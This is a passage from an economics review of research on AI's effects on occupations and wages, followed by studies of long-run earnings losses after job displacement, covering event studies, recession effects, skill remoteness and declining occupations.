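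Carpena and Galle's model may make it too easy for displaced clerks to move into factory work. It puts all administrative work into one occupation, so a move from billing to payroll doesn't appear. It then groups administrative work with sales, precision production and machine operation as "routine" work. As a result, most clerks in the model can become machine operators more easily than they can become managers. But Fan estimates that the divide between cognitive and manual skills is the hardest to cross. If displaced clerks can't easily take factory work, they would add more competition for office jobs than Carpena and Galle's figures allow for.

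Koca looks at competition in workers' next-best occupations. A translator who is displaced by AI and good at little else has no good alternative, whereas a displaced computer scientist may move into engineering and compete with the engineers there. Koca sorts workers into four types according to their pay in different occupations and the moves they made. The two generalist types, who are about equally good at everything, fare better than the two specialist types, because specialists who change occupation lose the advantage they had in their old job.

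The largest movement in Koca's simulation is into the jobs most exposed to AI, with many people leaving manufacturing and construction for business, law and administration. This happens because Koca assumes that workers spend the time AI saves on their remaining tasks. In financial services and accounting, where a chatbot classified 61% of tasks as automatable, output per worker rises to about 2.6 times its old level. In food production, where the share is 21%, it rises to only about 1.3 times. Prices of office services fall by less than productivity rises, so office pay goes up and attracts newcomers. Koca's paper starts from competition in the next-best occupation, but its results show little crowding by displaced office workers.

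### Whether AI replaces tasks or makes them easier

Freund and Mann start from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks. In an invented example, a clerical job is half records and half customer service. Ana is 44% more productive than an average clerk at records and average with customers, and Ben's skills are the reverse. Pay in the model depends on the weighted geometric average of the two skills, so both earn 20% more than an average clerk. If AI takes over the records, Ana loses her advantage and her pay falls by 17%. Ben spends all his time with customers, and his pay rises by 20%.

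The average pay of the two hardly changes, so data on average wages by occupation would miss both effects. Freund and Mann found the same problem on a larger scale. When they automated record processing in their model, average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks. Many of the best record processors had left these occupations, often for much lower pay, and people whom the record-keeping had kept out had entered. These newcomers gained the most.

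The 2025 version of Freund and Mann's paper holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so workers who move into an occupation do not lower the pay of others there. It therefore has no ripple effects of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. The 2026 revision lets prices respond. In the revised version, moderate exposure to AI now helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, though the effects vary widely within each occupation. Low earners gain more than high earners.

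Althoff and Reichardt add simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires but, unlike in automation, a person still does the work. They estimate that a worker whose skill falls one point short of a task's requirement, on a seven-point scale, is about 4% less productive at it. If AI lowers the requirement by a point, that worker catches up, while someone already qualified gains nothing.

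In their moderate scenario, the ratio of pay near the top (the 90th percentile) to pay near the bottom (the 10th) falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for the whole fall, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Average pay rises mostly because of augmentation, AI that makes people faster at their tasks, which adds 22%. Automation adds 8%, and simplification subtracts about 3%.

As Hosseini and Lichtinger argued, easier entry to an occupation also brings more competition. In the simulation, architecture and engineering is among the groups with the largest gains in employment and the largest falls in average pay. Part of that fall reflects less skilled people entering, so it doesn't mean that every engineer takes a pay cut. Office and administrative support loses so much work to automation that its total wage bill shrinks, even though average pay across the economy rises by more than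 a quarter.

### Whether people can learn new skills

In Koca's model and in Freund and Mann's 2025 version, workers keep the same skills for life. A record specialist can look for a job that suits her other skills, but she can't become better with customers. Fixed skills make losses larger for specialists, and older workers' skills may well be nearly fixed.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them. This makes it easier to recover from a badly timed career choice, at least for workers with enough years left to benefit. Gains in their simulation vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have the right skills while others have little time to acquire them. If AI makes tasks easier in the model, people learn less from doing them, and average skill levels fall, especially in verbal and technical work. Models with fixed skills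 can't include this effect.

Carpena and Galle's model does not include learning, but they estimate mobility separately by age. For moves between routine and non-routine work, a 1% difference in pay shifts employment by about 5.4% among workers under 33 and by 1.4% among those over 46. The estimates for the two younger groups are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 3, and the data cover 2000 to 2007. Still, the estimates suggest that an average across ages misses much of the risk to an older clerk.

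### Who gets the extra output

When AI raises an occupation's output, workers' pay depends on how far the price has to fall for customers to buy the extra. Carpena and Galle set the responsiveness of demand to price at 1.34, and Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57. Both values are above 1, so customers in these models spend more in total on a product when its price falls, which protects the pay of the workers who produce it.

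A Danish simulation by Valerie Smeets, Lin Tian and Sharon Traiberman makes the opposite assumption. According to Koca, they set the responsiveness of demand between sectors at 0.2, so selling 1% more takes a price cut of roughly 5%, and total revenue falls as output grows. In the simulation, the lowest earners end up worse off in absolute terms, while middle earners gain most. Koca thinks this assumption probably explains much of the disagreement, although the two studies also measure exposure differently.

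Demand matters less when AI mainly simplifies work. Althoff and Reichardt found a very similar effect on inequality when they repeated their simulation with a more detailed demand structure, in which the responsiveness between occupations in the same industry was 0.90.

All four simulations also assume, in workers' favour, that competition makes firms pass on the gains as higher pay or lower prices, so employers keep no extra profit. Freund and Mann note that their assumption of unlimited machinery at a fixed rental price tends to raise average wages. Althoff and Reichardt count only wage income and acknowledge that owners of capital may gain disproportionately. A model in which a few AI companies or large employers kept much of the gain could produce the same ripple effects but much less pay growth.

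Average gains are also uncertain because they depend heavily on adoption costs. Using surveys from 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimated that putting AI to use costs between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. Including these costs shrinks the rise in average pay in the moderate scenario from 28% to 0.3%, though inequality still falls by 15%. AI use has spread a good deal since 2024, so these estimates are probably too high for today.

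In three of the simulations (Carpena and Galle's, Althoff and Reichardt's, and Freund and Mann's revised one), lower earners gain most, but the size of the effect differs greatly. In the version of Carpena and Galle's model with unemployment and variable hours, income rises only slightly more for people who didn't finish high school (9.3%) than for those with postgraduate degrees (about 8.6%). The three results don't independently confirm each other, because all the teams rely on the same US database of tasks and on ratings under which AI can't do most manual work, which low earners do more of. None of the simulations combines language models with better robots.

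The models' treatment of unemployment is also optimistic. Althoff and Reichardt leave it out. Carpena and Galle include it, but the employment rate in their model rises whenever a group's pay prospects improve, so AI raises employment by 2.6%. We can learn little from this result about the months when many displaced clerks apply for the same few openings.

### Which disagreements data could settle

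Data on job moves would help most with ripple effects. Koca's records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, but applying the same method to later years could show whether workers are entering or leaving exposed office jobs. Such data would also show where the models are weak. In Freund and Mann's 2025 version, only 18% of workers stay in their occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey, so the model greatly overstates how easily workers move. Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts moves between 22 broad occupational groups fairly well (a correlation of 0.56 with actual moves), but it predicts moves between its 93 narrower groups poorly (0.20).

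Job adverts already provide some evidence on simplification. Since 2022, specialised vocabulary in adverts has declined in occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify more, with no difference in trend before then. This supports their account, but employers may also reword adverts when they stop hiring experienced staff. A better test would use data on which tasks people do before and after their employer adopts AI, linked to pay for both newcomers and existing staff. Simplification should raise the pay of less skilled workers relative to experts in the same job. The mechanism in Freund and Mann's model would instead favour people who are good at the tasks AI can't do, whatever their general skill level.

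Researchers could use prices and sales of services such as translation and bookkeeping to check whether demand grows enough to protect workers' pay. If spending on a service falls after AI makes it cheaper, the Danish assumption is closer to the truth for that service. The effect of relearning will take longer to measure, because researchers have to follow displaced workers for years. The division of gains between pay and profits will take even longer, and researchers can't measure it by comparing occupations.

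## How long earnings stay low after a job loss

Researchers have followed workers for up to two decades after earlier displacements. Most use a design that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, applied to Pennsylvania, where the steel industry was declining steeply in the early 1980s.

### The Pennsylvania event study

Employers in Pennsylvania reported each worker's pay to the state every quarter, so Jacobson and colleagues could follow a 5% sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. The records don't show why anyone left a job, so the researchers inferred it from how much the firm had shrunk. They counted workers as displaced if they had been with the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, and if its workforce a year later was at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. Some of these 6,435 people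 may have quit, but most people who leave a shrinking firm after six years or more have probably lost their jobs. The researchers compared them with workers who had as much seniority and stayed with one employer through 1986.

The people who left in the last three months of 1981 illustrate the method. The figures are in 1987 dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Average annual earnings | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
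|---|---|---|---|
| Left a shrinking firm at the end of 1981 | $21,900 | $19,800 | −$2,100 |
| Stayed with one employer | $24,700 | $27,800 | +$3,100 |
| Gap | $2,800 | $8,000 | $5,200 |

The displaced workers earned $2,100 a year less than they used to, while the comparison group's pay rose by $3,100 over the same years, so the job loss cost them about $5,200 a year, or 24% of their former pay. This estimate assumes that the pay gap between the two groups would otherwise have stayed at $2,800, which is plausible because it had been fairly constant until a year or two before the separations.

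An event study repeats this calculation for every quarter before and after the job loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimated the equation

earnings(i, t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × x(i, t) + Σ d(k) × D(k, i, t) + e(i, t)

for worker i in quarter t. Here a(i) is the worker's own permanent level of pay, g(t) is whatever moved everyone's pay in that quarter, x(i, t) stands for age and sex, and e(i, t) is chance. D(k, i, t) equals 1 if worker i lost the job k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. Each d(k) is therefore the average effect on earnings k quarters after the job loss, so d(20) is the effect after five years. The sum starts at k = −20, five years before the job loss, because a failing firm may cut overtime or send people home for a few weeks long before it dismisses them.

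Pay began to fall about three years before the job loss, and by the last quarter in the old job it was about $1,000 below the expected level. In the fifth year after the job loss, workers still earned about $1,600 a quarter less than expected, or roughly 25% of their 1979 earnings. The loss had barely shrunk since the third year. If it continued until they were 65, it would cost each of them about $80,000 in present value, which gives less weight to later losses. At most a quarter of that comes from time out of work, and the rest from lower pay in later jobs.

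Losses after five years were 26% for men and 32% for women, and differed little by age. They were 40% in primary metals and 29% in shops and wholesale firms. In finance, insurance and real estate the loss was only 3.5%, though that estimate comes from 183 people. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that skills in these industries may transfer more easily between employers, or that growth in the industries made it easier to find a similar job. If growth was the reason, office workers could lose that protection if AI displaces people from several related occupations at once.

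### Losing a job when many others are searching

In the panel data, recessions are the closest case to many people looking for work at once. Jacobson and colleagues estimated the earnings loss after five years at 34% for workers who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the labour market there was very weak, and 19% for those in Philadelphia in 1985, when the market was strong.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied much the same method to the whole United States, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main sample is men aged 50 or younger who had worked at least three years for an employer of 50 or more people and left during a mass layoff. They define a mass layoff as a lasting cut of at least 30% in the employer's workforce. They discounted the losses at 5% a year, added them up over 20 years, and divided the total by the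 worker's former annual pay.

| National unemployment when the job ended | Loss, in years of former pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

The average loss is 1.4 years of pay for people who lose their jobs when unemployment is below 6%, half the 2.82 years for the worst years. The worst category covers only about two years between 1980 and 2005, so the 2.82 is less certain than it looks. A straight line fitted to all the annual estimates gives a smaller difference, with the loss rising from 1.6 years of pay at 5% unemployment to 2.5 at 9%. Davis and von Wachter also had to extrapolate losses after the tenth year, and they applied the same rate of recovery to job losses in good and bad years.

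In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected, compared with 25% for those who lost them in an expansion. Between ten and twenty years later, the shortfall was still 15–20% for the recession group and about 10% for the expansion group. The two groups' earnings follow roughly parallel paths, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the state of the labour market when the job was lost, and the later economic recovery doesn't undo it. A short period with too many applicants could therefore reduce people's pay for decades.

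Recessions also remove much of the advantage of being young. In expansions, displaced men in their twenties lost 7.8% of their expected earnings, about half the 15.1% that men in their forties lost. In recessions both groups lost about 22%. The models in the previous sections assume or estimate that younger workers adapt more easily, but that ability is worth much less when few employers are hiring. (The figures cover 20 years for the younger men and 15 for the older ones, so the comparison is rough.)

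Germany has stronger job protection and more generous benefits, but the pattern there is similar. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) matched each displaced West German man to a similar man who hadn't lost his job. The loss in the first years ranged from 13% of earnings at the best point of the business cycle to 25% at the worst. Ten years after losing their jobs, the displaced men still earned about 15% less than their matches.

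### Crowding or better jobs lost

In the US data, the average loss is 1.59 years of pay for jobs lost in expansions and 2.50 for jobs lost in recessions, so nearly two-thirds of the recession loss would have occurred even in good times. The remaining 0.9 years could come from crowding, in which too many people compete for too few openings. Or it could be that recessions end different jobs, perhaps better-paid ones whose holders have more pay to lose, or jobs held by people who would have struggled in any market.

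Schmieder and colleagues could test the second explanation because their data cover both workers and their employers. It explains almost none of the link between unemployment and the wage loss in Germany. The link barely changed when they adjusted for the workers' earning power, tenure and experience and for how well the old employer paid. High-paying employers also didn't account for a larger share of displaced workers in downturns. Schmieder and colleagues think this may be because they studied only settled workers at medium-sized and large employers. Davis and von Wachter didn't run the same test, so 0.9 years of pay is best read as an upper estimate of what crowding adds in the United States.

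In Germany, when unemployment rises by two percentage points in a year, displaced workers' average loss in daily wages grows from about 7% to 13%. Moves to lower-paying employers account for about half of that increase. Time out of work roughly doubles in recessions, from a little over two months, and people who are out of work longer return at lower pay. About half of this pay penalty also comes from joining lower-paying employers.

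These results are consistent with crowding but don't isolate its effect. A recession both increases the number of people looking for work and cuts hiring at better-paying firms, and the data don't show what would happen if only one of these changed. In a clustered AI shock, both would probably happen within the worker pool.

Earnings losses from AI displacement could be smaller or larger than those from a recession. When only office jobs are shrinking, a displaced clerk has a better chance of finding work in healthcare or construction than in a recession. But firms that have automated their billing probably won't hire clerks again the way employers do after a recession.

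Long searches alone don't explain losses of this size. Davis and von Wachter tried to reproduce them with standard models of unemployment, in which workers and employers need time to find each other. Even the most successful version produced less than a quarter of the observed loss, and the result hardly varied with the state of the economy. The gap is even wider for Fan's model, in which losing a particular job lowers earnings only through the fall in pay for the occupation. The lasting losses in the event studies are separate from that fall and occur even when demand for the occupation is stable.

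### What people lose along with the job

Workers who lose a job can lose several kinds of pay. Some employers pay everyone well, and a worker who moves from one of them to an ordinary employer loses that premium. Some workers earn more because they fit a particular job unusually well, and some because they have built up seniority or skills that are useful only at the old firm. Others have occupational skills that their next job doesn't use.

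Economists estimate an employer's pay premium by following people who change jobs. If workers' pay typically rises 10% when they join a firm and falls 10% when they leave, the firm's premium is about 10%. The value of a good match is what a worker earns at a particular employer beyond that employer's premium and what the worker tends to earn anywhere.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State, where employers report hours as well as pay. The workers had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later they earned about 15% less than a comparison group, and lower hourly pay accounted for about 70% of that loss. Losing the pay premium offered by their old employer explained only 17% of the fall in hourly pay, while losing a good match between worker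 and employer explained 57%. The remaining 26% includes lost seniority, lost firm-specific skills and any stigma from the job loss.

The employer premium played a small part because most people did not move to worse-paying employers. Lachowska and colleagues ranked employers by premium, divided them into fifths, and found that 70% of displaced workers moved to an employer in the same fifth as their old one or a higher one. People who moved to an equally generous employer could still expect hourly pay about 16% lower two years after the job loss.

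Lost employer premiums explain roughly three-quarters of the wage loss in Germany but only about 15% in Washington. Schmieder and colleagues found that part of the difference comes from who lost their jobs. Displaced Germans came more often from high-premium employers, so they had more premium to lose. If they had moved between types of employer in the Washington pattern, premiums would have explained about half of the German loss. If displaced Washington workers had followed the German pattern, premiums would have explained a little over 30% of their loss. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that formal training in Germany makes skills less specific to one job, but they call this speculation.

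The Washington results probably apply better to American office workers than the Pennsylvania results do. In the Washington sample, 38% of the displaced workers came from a group of industries that includes information, finance, and professional and administrative services, whereas about three-quarters of the Pennsylvania workers came from manufacturing. But the Washington sample has only 2,690 displaced workers, all from one state in one deep recession.

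This distinction affects how a clustered shock might harm workers. If they mainly lose an employer premium, their recovery depends on whether good employers are hiring and how many others apply to them. If they mainly lose a good match, they need time to search and turn down poor offers, which is difficult when there are six applicants for each opening.

Changing occupation adds to the loss. Frank Neffke, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Simon Wiederhold studied German workers who lost their jobs between 1975 and 2010 for reasons unrelated to their performance. According to *Dismissal increases occupation change probability eleven-fold*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where two of them work, displaced workers changed occupation 11 to 12 times as often as similar workers who kept their jobs. After 15 years, those who switched still earned 16.5% less than if they had continued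 in their old occupation, compared with a loss of 8.7% for those who found work in the same occupation. The loss also depended on how well workers' skills carried over, and those who moved to less demanding work did worst.

The two figures give a rough idea of what forced switching could cost. Suppose 40% of displaced clerks would normally change occupation, and a clustered shock raises that to 80%. If switchers lose 16.5% and stayers 8.7%, the average long-run loss rises from 11.8% to 14.9%. This modest increase assumes that the shock doesn't change the loss within each group. Both groups would probably lose more in a crowded market, because stayers would compete with more clerks for each job and switchers would more often have to take whatever they could get. On the other hand, some of the gap between the groups may come from the type of person who switches, in which case forced switching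 would add less to the loss.

Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern between industries. Five years after losing their jobs, manufacturing workers who found work in the same narrow industry still had earnings losses of 17%, compared with 19% for those who moved elsewhere within manufacturing and 38% for those who left manufacturing. Even workers who stayed in the same industry had large losses, which fits the Washington finding that much of the loss is tied to the particular job.

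### A few very large losses

An average loss of 25% could mean that everyone loses a quarter of their pay, or that a quarter of people lose everything. To see how losses varied, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, estimated them individually for 15,500 people who lost their jobs when West German workplaces closed between 2000 and 2005. For each person, they picked 20 people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation who kept their jobs and had the most similar past earnings. They then weighted the earnings of those 20 to match the displaced worker's earnings before the closure as closely as possible. This weighted average, called a synthetic control, estimates what that person would have earned afterwards if the workplace had not closed.

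Over five years the average loss was 1.26 years of pay, but the most common loss was 0.28 years, or about three months' pay. Nearly a quarter of displaced workers earned more than their synthetic controls. Others earned almost nothing for years, which raised the average loss.

When Hanushek and colleagues ranked displaced workers by the size of their loss and divided them into tenths, average earnings in the six worst tenths didn't return to their earlier path. The typical worker therefore had a lasting loss, though a much smaller one than the average, and the researchers' description of most displaced workers as recovering quickly seems too optimistic. Davis and von Wachter cite American evidence that the median loss is about as large as the average one and lasts longer, so losses may be more evenly spread in the United States.

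The very large losses are probably overstated too. People who became self-employed, joined the civil service or retired early disappear from the German records, and the study counts them as earning nothing. Among women, a second cluster of losses appears at around four years' pay, which suggests that many of them left the workforce. Some may have chosen to leave, though their lost earnings are still real.

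It is hard to predict which displaced workers will lose the most. Age, sex, education, occupation, region and the closing firm together explain only 17% of the variation in losses. The study included 30 workers displaced when a heating and ventilation firm closed in 2000. About a third of them had immediate, sharp losses, while many others kept pace with their synthetic controls, even though most of the 30 had the same kind of training.

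People who recovered had often changed employer, occupation or region soon after the closure. Those with catastrophic losses made fewer such changes at first, then went through a series of jobs without regaining their old pay. In the long run, they changed jobs about as often as those who recovered. This qualifies the finding that people who switch occupation lose more, because a quick, well-chosen switch can work out well. But a data-entry clerk can make such a switch only if a related occupation is hiring, so a clustered shock might turn many people who would have recovered into long-term losers. The study can't test that, because the closures it covers weren't concentrated in related occupations.

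### Selection, long tenure and the comparison group

Employers may dismiss their weakest workers, whose pay might have lagged anyway. The term a(i) in the event study removes fixed differences between workers, but not differences in how fast their pay would have grown. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), a longer, more technical version of the Pennsylvania study, therefore also includes an individual trend for each worker, and the estimated losses become slightly larger. Davis and von Wachter cite a different test, which compares everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that didn't, and it gives similar results. The selection of weaker workers probably explains only a small part of the losses.

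The choice of workers studied is a more serious limit. Workers with as much seniority as those in the Pennsylvania study made up about 18% of displaced Americans in the early 1980s. The 25% loss applies to these long-serving workers, who have more to lose, and someone who has spent a year in a call centre would probably lose less. Davis and von Wachter report that even people with under three years in the job have non-negligible losses. Nearly all of these studies also leave out small employers.

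Researchers also have to decide how to treat workers who disappear from the records. Of the long-serving workers who left their employers, Jacobson and colleagues dropped the roughly 25% who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania, some of whom had moved to other states. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. The true loss is probably between the two estimates.

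The estimates can vary with the choice of comparison group. The Pennsylvania comparison workers kept one job for the whole period, so they were unusually fortunate. Davis and von Wachter required only that their comparison workers stay for about three years. Adding people who quit or left in smaller layoffs during those years lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter. In Washington, the loss after five years was about 15% measured against the main comparison group, people who had claimed unemployment benefits at some point, and 23% in a broader sample without that condition.

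Studies can underestimate earnings losses when the same event also harms the comparison group. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with coworkers who kept their jobs at the same shrinking firms, the estimated loss fell by about 20%, because those coworkers' earnings had suffered too. In a clustered shock, occupational spillover would also hold down the pay of clerks at other firms, whom an event study would use as its comparison group.

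An event study that compares displaced workers with those who kept their jobs could miss much of the total loss. Suppose 100 clerks earn the same, ten lose their jobs, and the study finds that those ten now earn 25% less than the other 90. If competition has also cut the pay of the other 90 by 3%, the displaced clerks have lost about 27% of their original pay. The other 90 have together lost almost as much as the ten, but the study's estimate would include none of their loss.

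## Job loss when similar jobs are scarce or disappearing

Workers displaced in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania lost about a quarter of their former pay on average. Such averages combine people who had plenty of similar jobs to apply for with people who had almost none. Several economists have tried to separate these groups by comparing displaced workers by whether similar jobs existed nearby or whether their occupation was shrinking. Others have followed everyone in a shrinking occupation, including the many who never lost a job, and found much smaller losses.

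### Few similar jobs nearby

A laid-off machine operator has more similar jobs to apply for in Charlotte, North Carolina, a centre of production and transport, than in San Diego, where the largest employers are a university, two healthcare companies and a maker of wireless technology. Macaluso (2023), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, put a number on this difference. O*NET, the Labor Department database that Fan also used, rates how much of each of 35 skills an occupation requires. Macaluso defined the distance between two occupations as the average gap between their ratings. Local skill remoteness is then a job's average distance from all the jobs in its city:

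R(j, c) = Σ ω(k, c) × d(j, k)

Here d(j, k) is the distance between occupations j and k, and ω(k, c) is occupation k's share of employment in city c, so common jobs get more weight than rare ones.

Suppose a billing clerk's job is at a distance of 0.3 from other office work, 1.0 from healthcare and 1.5 from factory work. In a city where 60% of jobs are in offices, 20% in healthcare and 20% in factories, her remoteness is 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.68. In a city where the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, it is 1.06.

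Macaluso applied the measure to 2,009 Americans who lost a full-time job between 1994 and 2014 because their workplace closed or their employer cut the position. They came from a survey that has followed one generation since 1979. In the month of the layoff, workers whose old job was more remote than the median earned $491 less than the others. The gap then settled at around $200 a month and was still there four years later. It added up to $10,111, or about five months' pay for the median worker, and made the total loss 17.7% larger.

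People from remote jobs found work about as quickly as the others, with a median of 12 weeks out of work in both groups. They lost more because their new jobs paid about 95 cents an hour less on average. After four years, 63% of them were working in a different occupation, compared with 57% of the others, and those who switched had moved about 17% further from their old skills. Macaluso's estimates suggest that a long move of this kind costs about $60 a month, so distance explains only part of the gap. Some of the gap in dollars may also reflect higher starting pay, since the same percentage loss is a larger amount for a better-paid worker. The median worker in a remote job had earned $2,275 a month, against $1,888 for the others.

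Office and administrative jobs are among the least remote in Macaluso's data, because many other occupations use the same skills. But the measure can understate how hard it would be for a clerk to find similar work, because it counts nearby jobs whether or not employers are filling them. If AI eliminated half the office jobs in the first invented city, the clerk's remoteness would rise from 0.68 to 0.84. If the offices kept their staff but stopped hiring, it would stay at 0.68, although no office would hire her. Macaluso found that shares of vacancies and shares of employment are very highly correlated where data on both exist, but the two would diverge in a hiring freeze. The measure also puts all office work into one of about twenty broad groups, so it records no distance between billing and payroll.

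Remote jobs make up more of the layoffs in recessions (55%) than in booms (49%). This probably explains very little of why losing a job in a recession costs more, though Macaluso suggests that it is part of the reason. If six more of every hundred laid-off workers lose a remote job, and each loses an extra $10,111, the average loss rises by about $600 over four years, a little more than a week's pay. In the national data, the gap in losses between recessions and expansions was 0.9 years of pay, though over 20 years.

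### Shrinking and fast-changing occupations

Remoteness describes which jobs exist in a place at one time. Bana (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, examined whether a worker's own occupation was shrinking in her state. The United States has no reliable yearly count of jobs by detailed occupation and state, so Bana predicted the growth of 324 occupations from the growth of the industries that employ them. For example, if a state's hospitals are growing, predicted demand for billing clerks there rises.

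Bana used a government survey of people who had lost a full-time job between 2001 and 2013 because their workplace closed or moved. Workers whose occupations had predicted growth about four percentage points lower (one standard deviation) spent 16.1% more time out of work. Among those who had found a new job, the same difference in predicted growth was associated with 9.2% lower weekly pay. After accounting for the occupation's growth, Bana found that the growth of the worker's former industry mattered little. This implies that a payroll clerk who loses a job at a failing steel firm fares better than one in a state where every kind of employer is cutting payroll work.

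Bana's estimates, applied to the official projections for data entry, give a rough idea of how the speed of an occupation's decline affects displaced workers. BLS expects data-entry jobs to fall by 25.5% over ten years, or about 2.9% a year, while total employment grows by about 0.3% a year. With that 3.2-point gap, a displaced data-entry clerk would be out of work about 13% longer, and earn about 7% less afterwards, than someone displaced from an occupation growing at the average rate. If the same fall took three years, the gap would be almost 10 points a year, and the estimates would rise to 39% and 22%. The three-year estimates assume that the effect grows linearly well beyond the usual range of Bana's data, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

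Bana's method also doesn't capture automation within industries, because it holds each occupation's share of each industry at its 2002–03 level. If every industry replaced its typists with software, predicted demand for typists wouldn't change. The results are therefore about lost demand in general, which often came from a downturn in the industries concerned. Bana found that growth in the year of the job loss mattered more than growth one or two years earlier, and took this as a sign that the conditions were temporary, which automation probably would not be.

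Losing a job can lead to a larger pay cut even when the worker's occupation isn't shrinking. In the model in Braxton and Taska (2022), *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, a new technology raises both the pay and the skill requirements of new jobs in an occupation but leaves existing jobs unchanged. A worker who can't meet the new requirements is unaffected until she loses her job, and then has to take lower-paid work in another occupation.

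Suppose a bookkeeping job pays $50,000, the new version of the job pays $55,000, and the fallback job in another occupation pays $40,000. If a share π of displaced bookkeepers can't do the new version, the average pay of all displaced bookkeepers is 40,000π + 55,000(1 − π), which is below $50,000 whenever π is more than a third. In the model, the people who have to change occupation bear all of the loss, and those who can stay gain.

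Braxton and Taska measured technological change in an occupation by the rise in the share of its job adverts asking for computer or software skills between 2007 and 2017. Occupations with the largest rises were, on average, neither shrinking nor growing. Their average pay rose faster than in other occupations, and pay within them became more unequal. A forecast based on job numbers would therefore miss the risk to displaced workers in these occupations. AI may have different effects where it simplifies tasks, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

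### Routine workers in Sweden

Yakymovych (2022), in *Consequences of job loss for routine workers*, studied workers in Sweden whose occupations machines had been taking over for decades. The sample contains 84,896 workers whose workplaces closed or cut at least 80% of their staff between 1997 and 2014. Yakymovych classed the most routine quarter of jobs as routine, mainly machine operation, clerical work, elementary jobs and some crafts. He estimated the losses of displaced routine and non-routine workers by comparing each group with similar workers in the same kind of job whose workplaces had not closed or shrunk in this way, and then compared the two groups' losses.

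In Yakymovych's Swedish data, the labour income of displaced routine workers fell by 20 percentage points more in the first year than that of other displaced workers, and the difference remained significant for eight years. Over ten years, routine workers lost an additional year's worth of their former earnings and spent 180 more days unemployed, half of them in the first year. Most of the initial gap came from not finding work, whereas in Macaluso's American data it came from lower pay. This may be partly because Swedish unions and employers set minimum pay by collective agreement, which limits how far a displaced worker can undercut others to get a job.

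Moving to non-routine work didn't reduce these losses. The people who switched did worse in the short to medium run than those who went on doing routine work. Earlier American research had found wage gains for workers who moved from routine to non-routine cognitive jobs, and Yakymovych suggests that more of the displaced Swedes had switched because they had no choice. The result doesn't show that switching itself is harmful, since those who could find another routine job may have had better prospects anyway. But it does suggest that the existence of growing non-routine occupations is not much immediate help to a displaced machine operator or clerk. (Yakymovych had no occupational data for 52% of otherwise eligible displaced workers, mostly because the wage survey covers only about half of private-sector employees.)

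Economists at Goldman Sachs found a smaller penalty in the United States. Over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to a passage of their 2026 note quoted in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shortfall was therefore roughly twice as large for workers displaced by technology as for other displaced workers. Younger workers have adjusted more flexibly in the past, according to the note. In American recessions, though, displaced young men lost most of that advantage.

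### Everyone in a declining occupation

Most people in a shrinking occupation never go through a mass layoff. Some retire, some leave for better jobs, and many stay until the end of their careers. To include all these workers, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed everyone in Sweden who worked in 1985 in an occupation that later declined, tracking them from 1986 to 2013.

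Edin and colleagues identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986 and 2018 editions of a US government handbook that gives employment figures and forecasts for hundreds of occupations. Their main definition of a decline is a fall in employment of at least 25%. They then used Swedish records to see what happened to people who had been in those occupations. The American classification worked well enough in Sweden, where employment in these occupations grew 20 to 40 log points less than in others (a gap of roughly 18% to 33%).

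Edin and colleagues compared these workers with people of the same sex, age, education, income and location in 1985. After these adjustments, the two groups had similar cognitive test results, parents' earnings and earnings before 1985, so it is unlikely that weaker workers were concentrated in the occupations that later declined.

| Comparison | Loss of earnings, 1986–2013 | Loss of employment |
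|---|---|---|
| Similar workers in other occupations | about 5% | about 2% |
| Similar workers in similar occupations and industries | about 2% | about 1% |
| Lowest-paid third within each declining occupation | 8–11% | |

A 5% loss of earnings over 28 years is about 1.4 years of average earnings, so the upper estimate isn't trivial. But displaced American men lost 10% to 20% over 20 years. In declining Swedish occupations, only the lowest-paid third lost a similar share.

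#### Why the estimate is an upper bound

Edin and colleagues call 2–5% an upper bound on what workers in declining occupations lost. Their comparison group probably gained from new technology, because demand rose for occupations that worked with it and rising incomes raised demand generally. Part of the measured gap is therefore probably the comparison group's gain.

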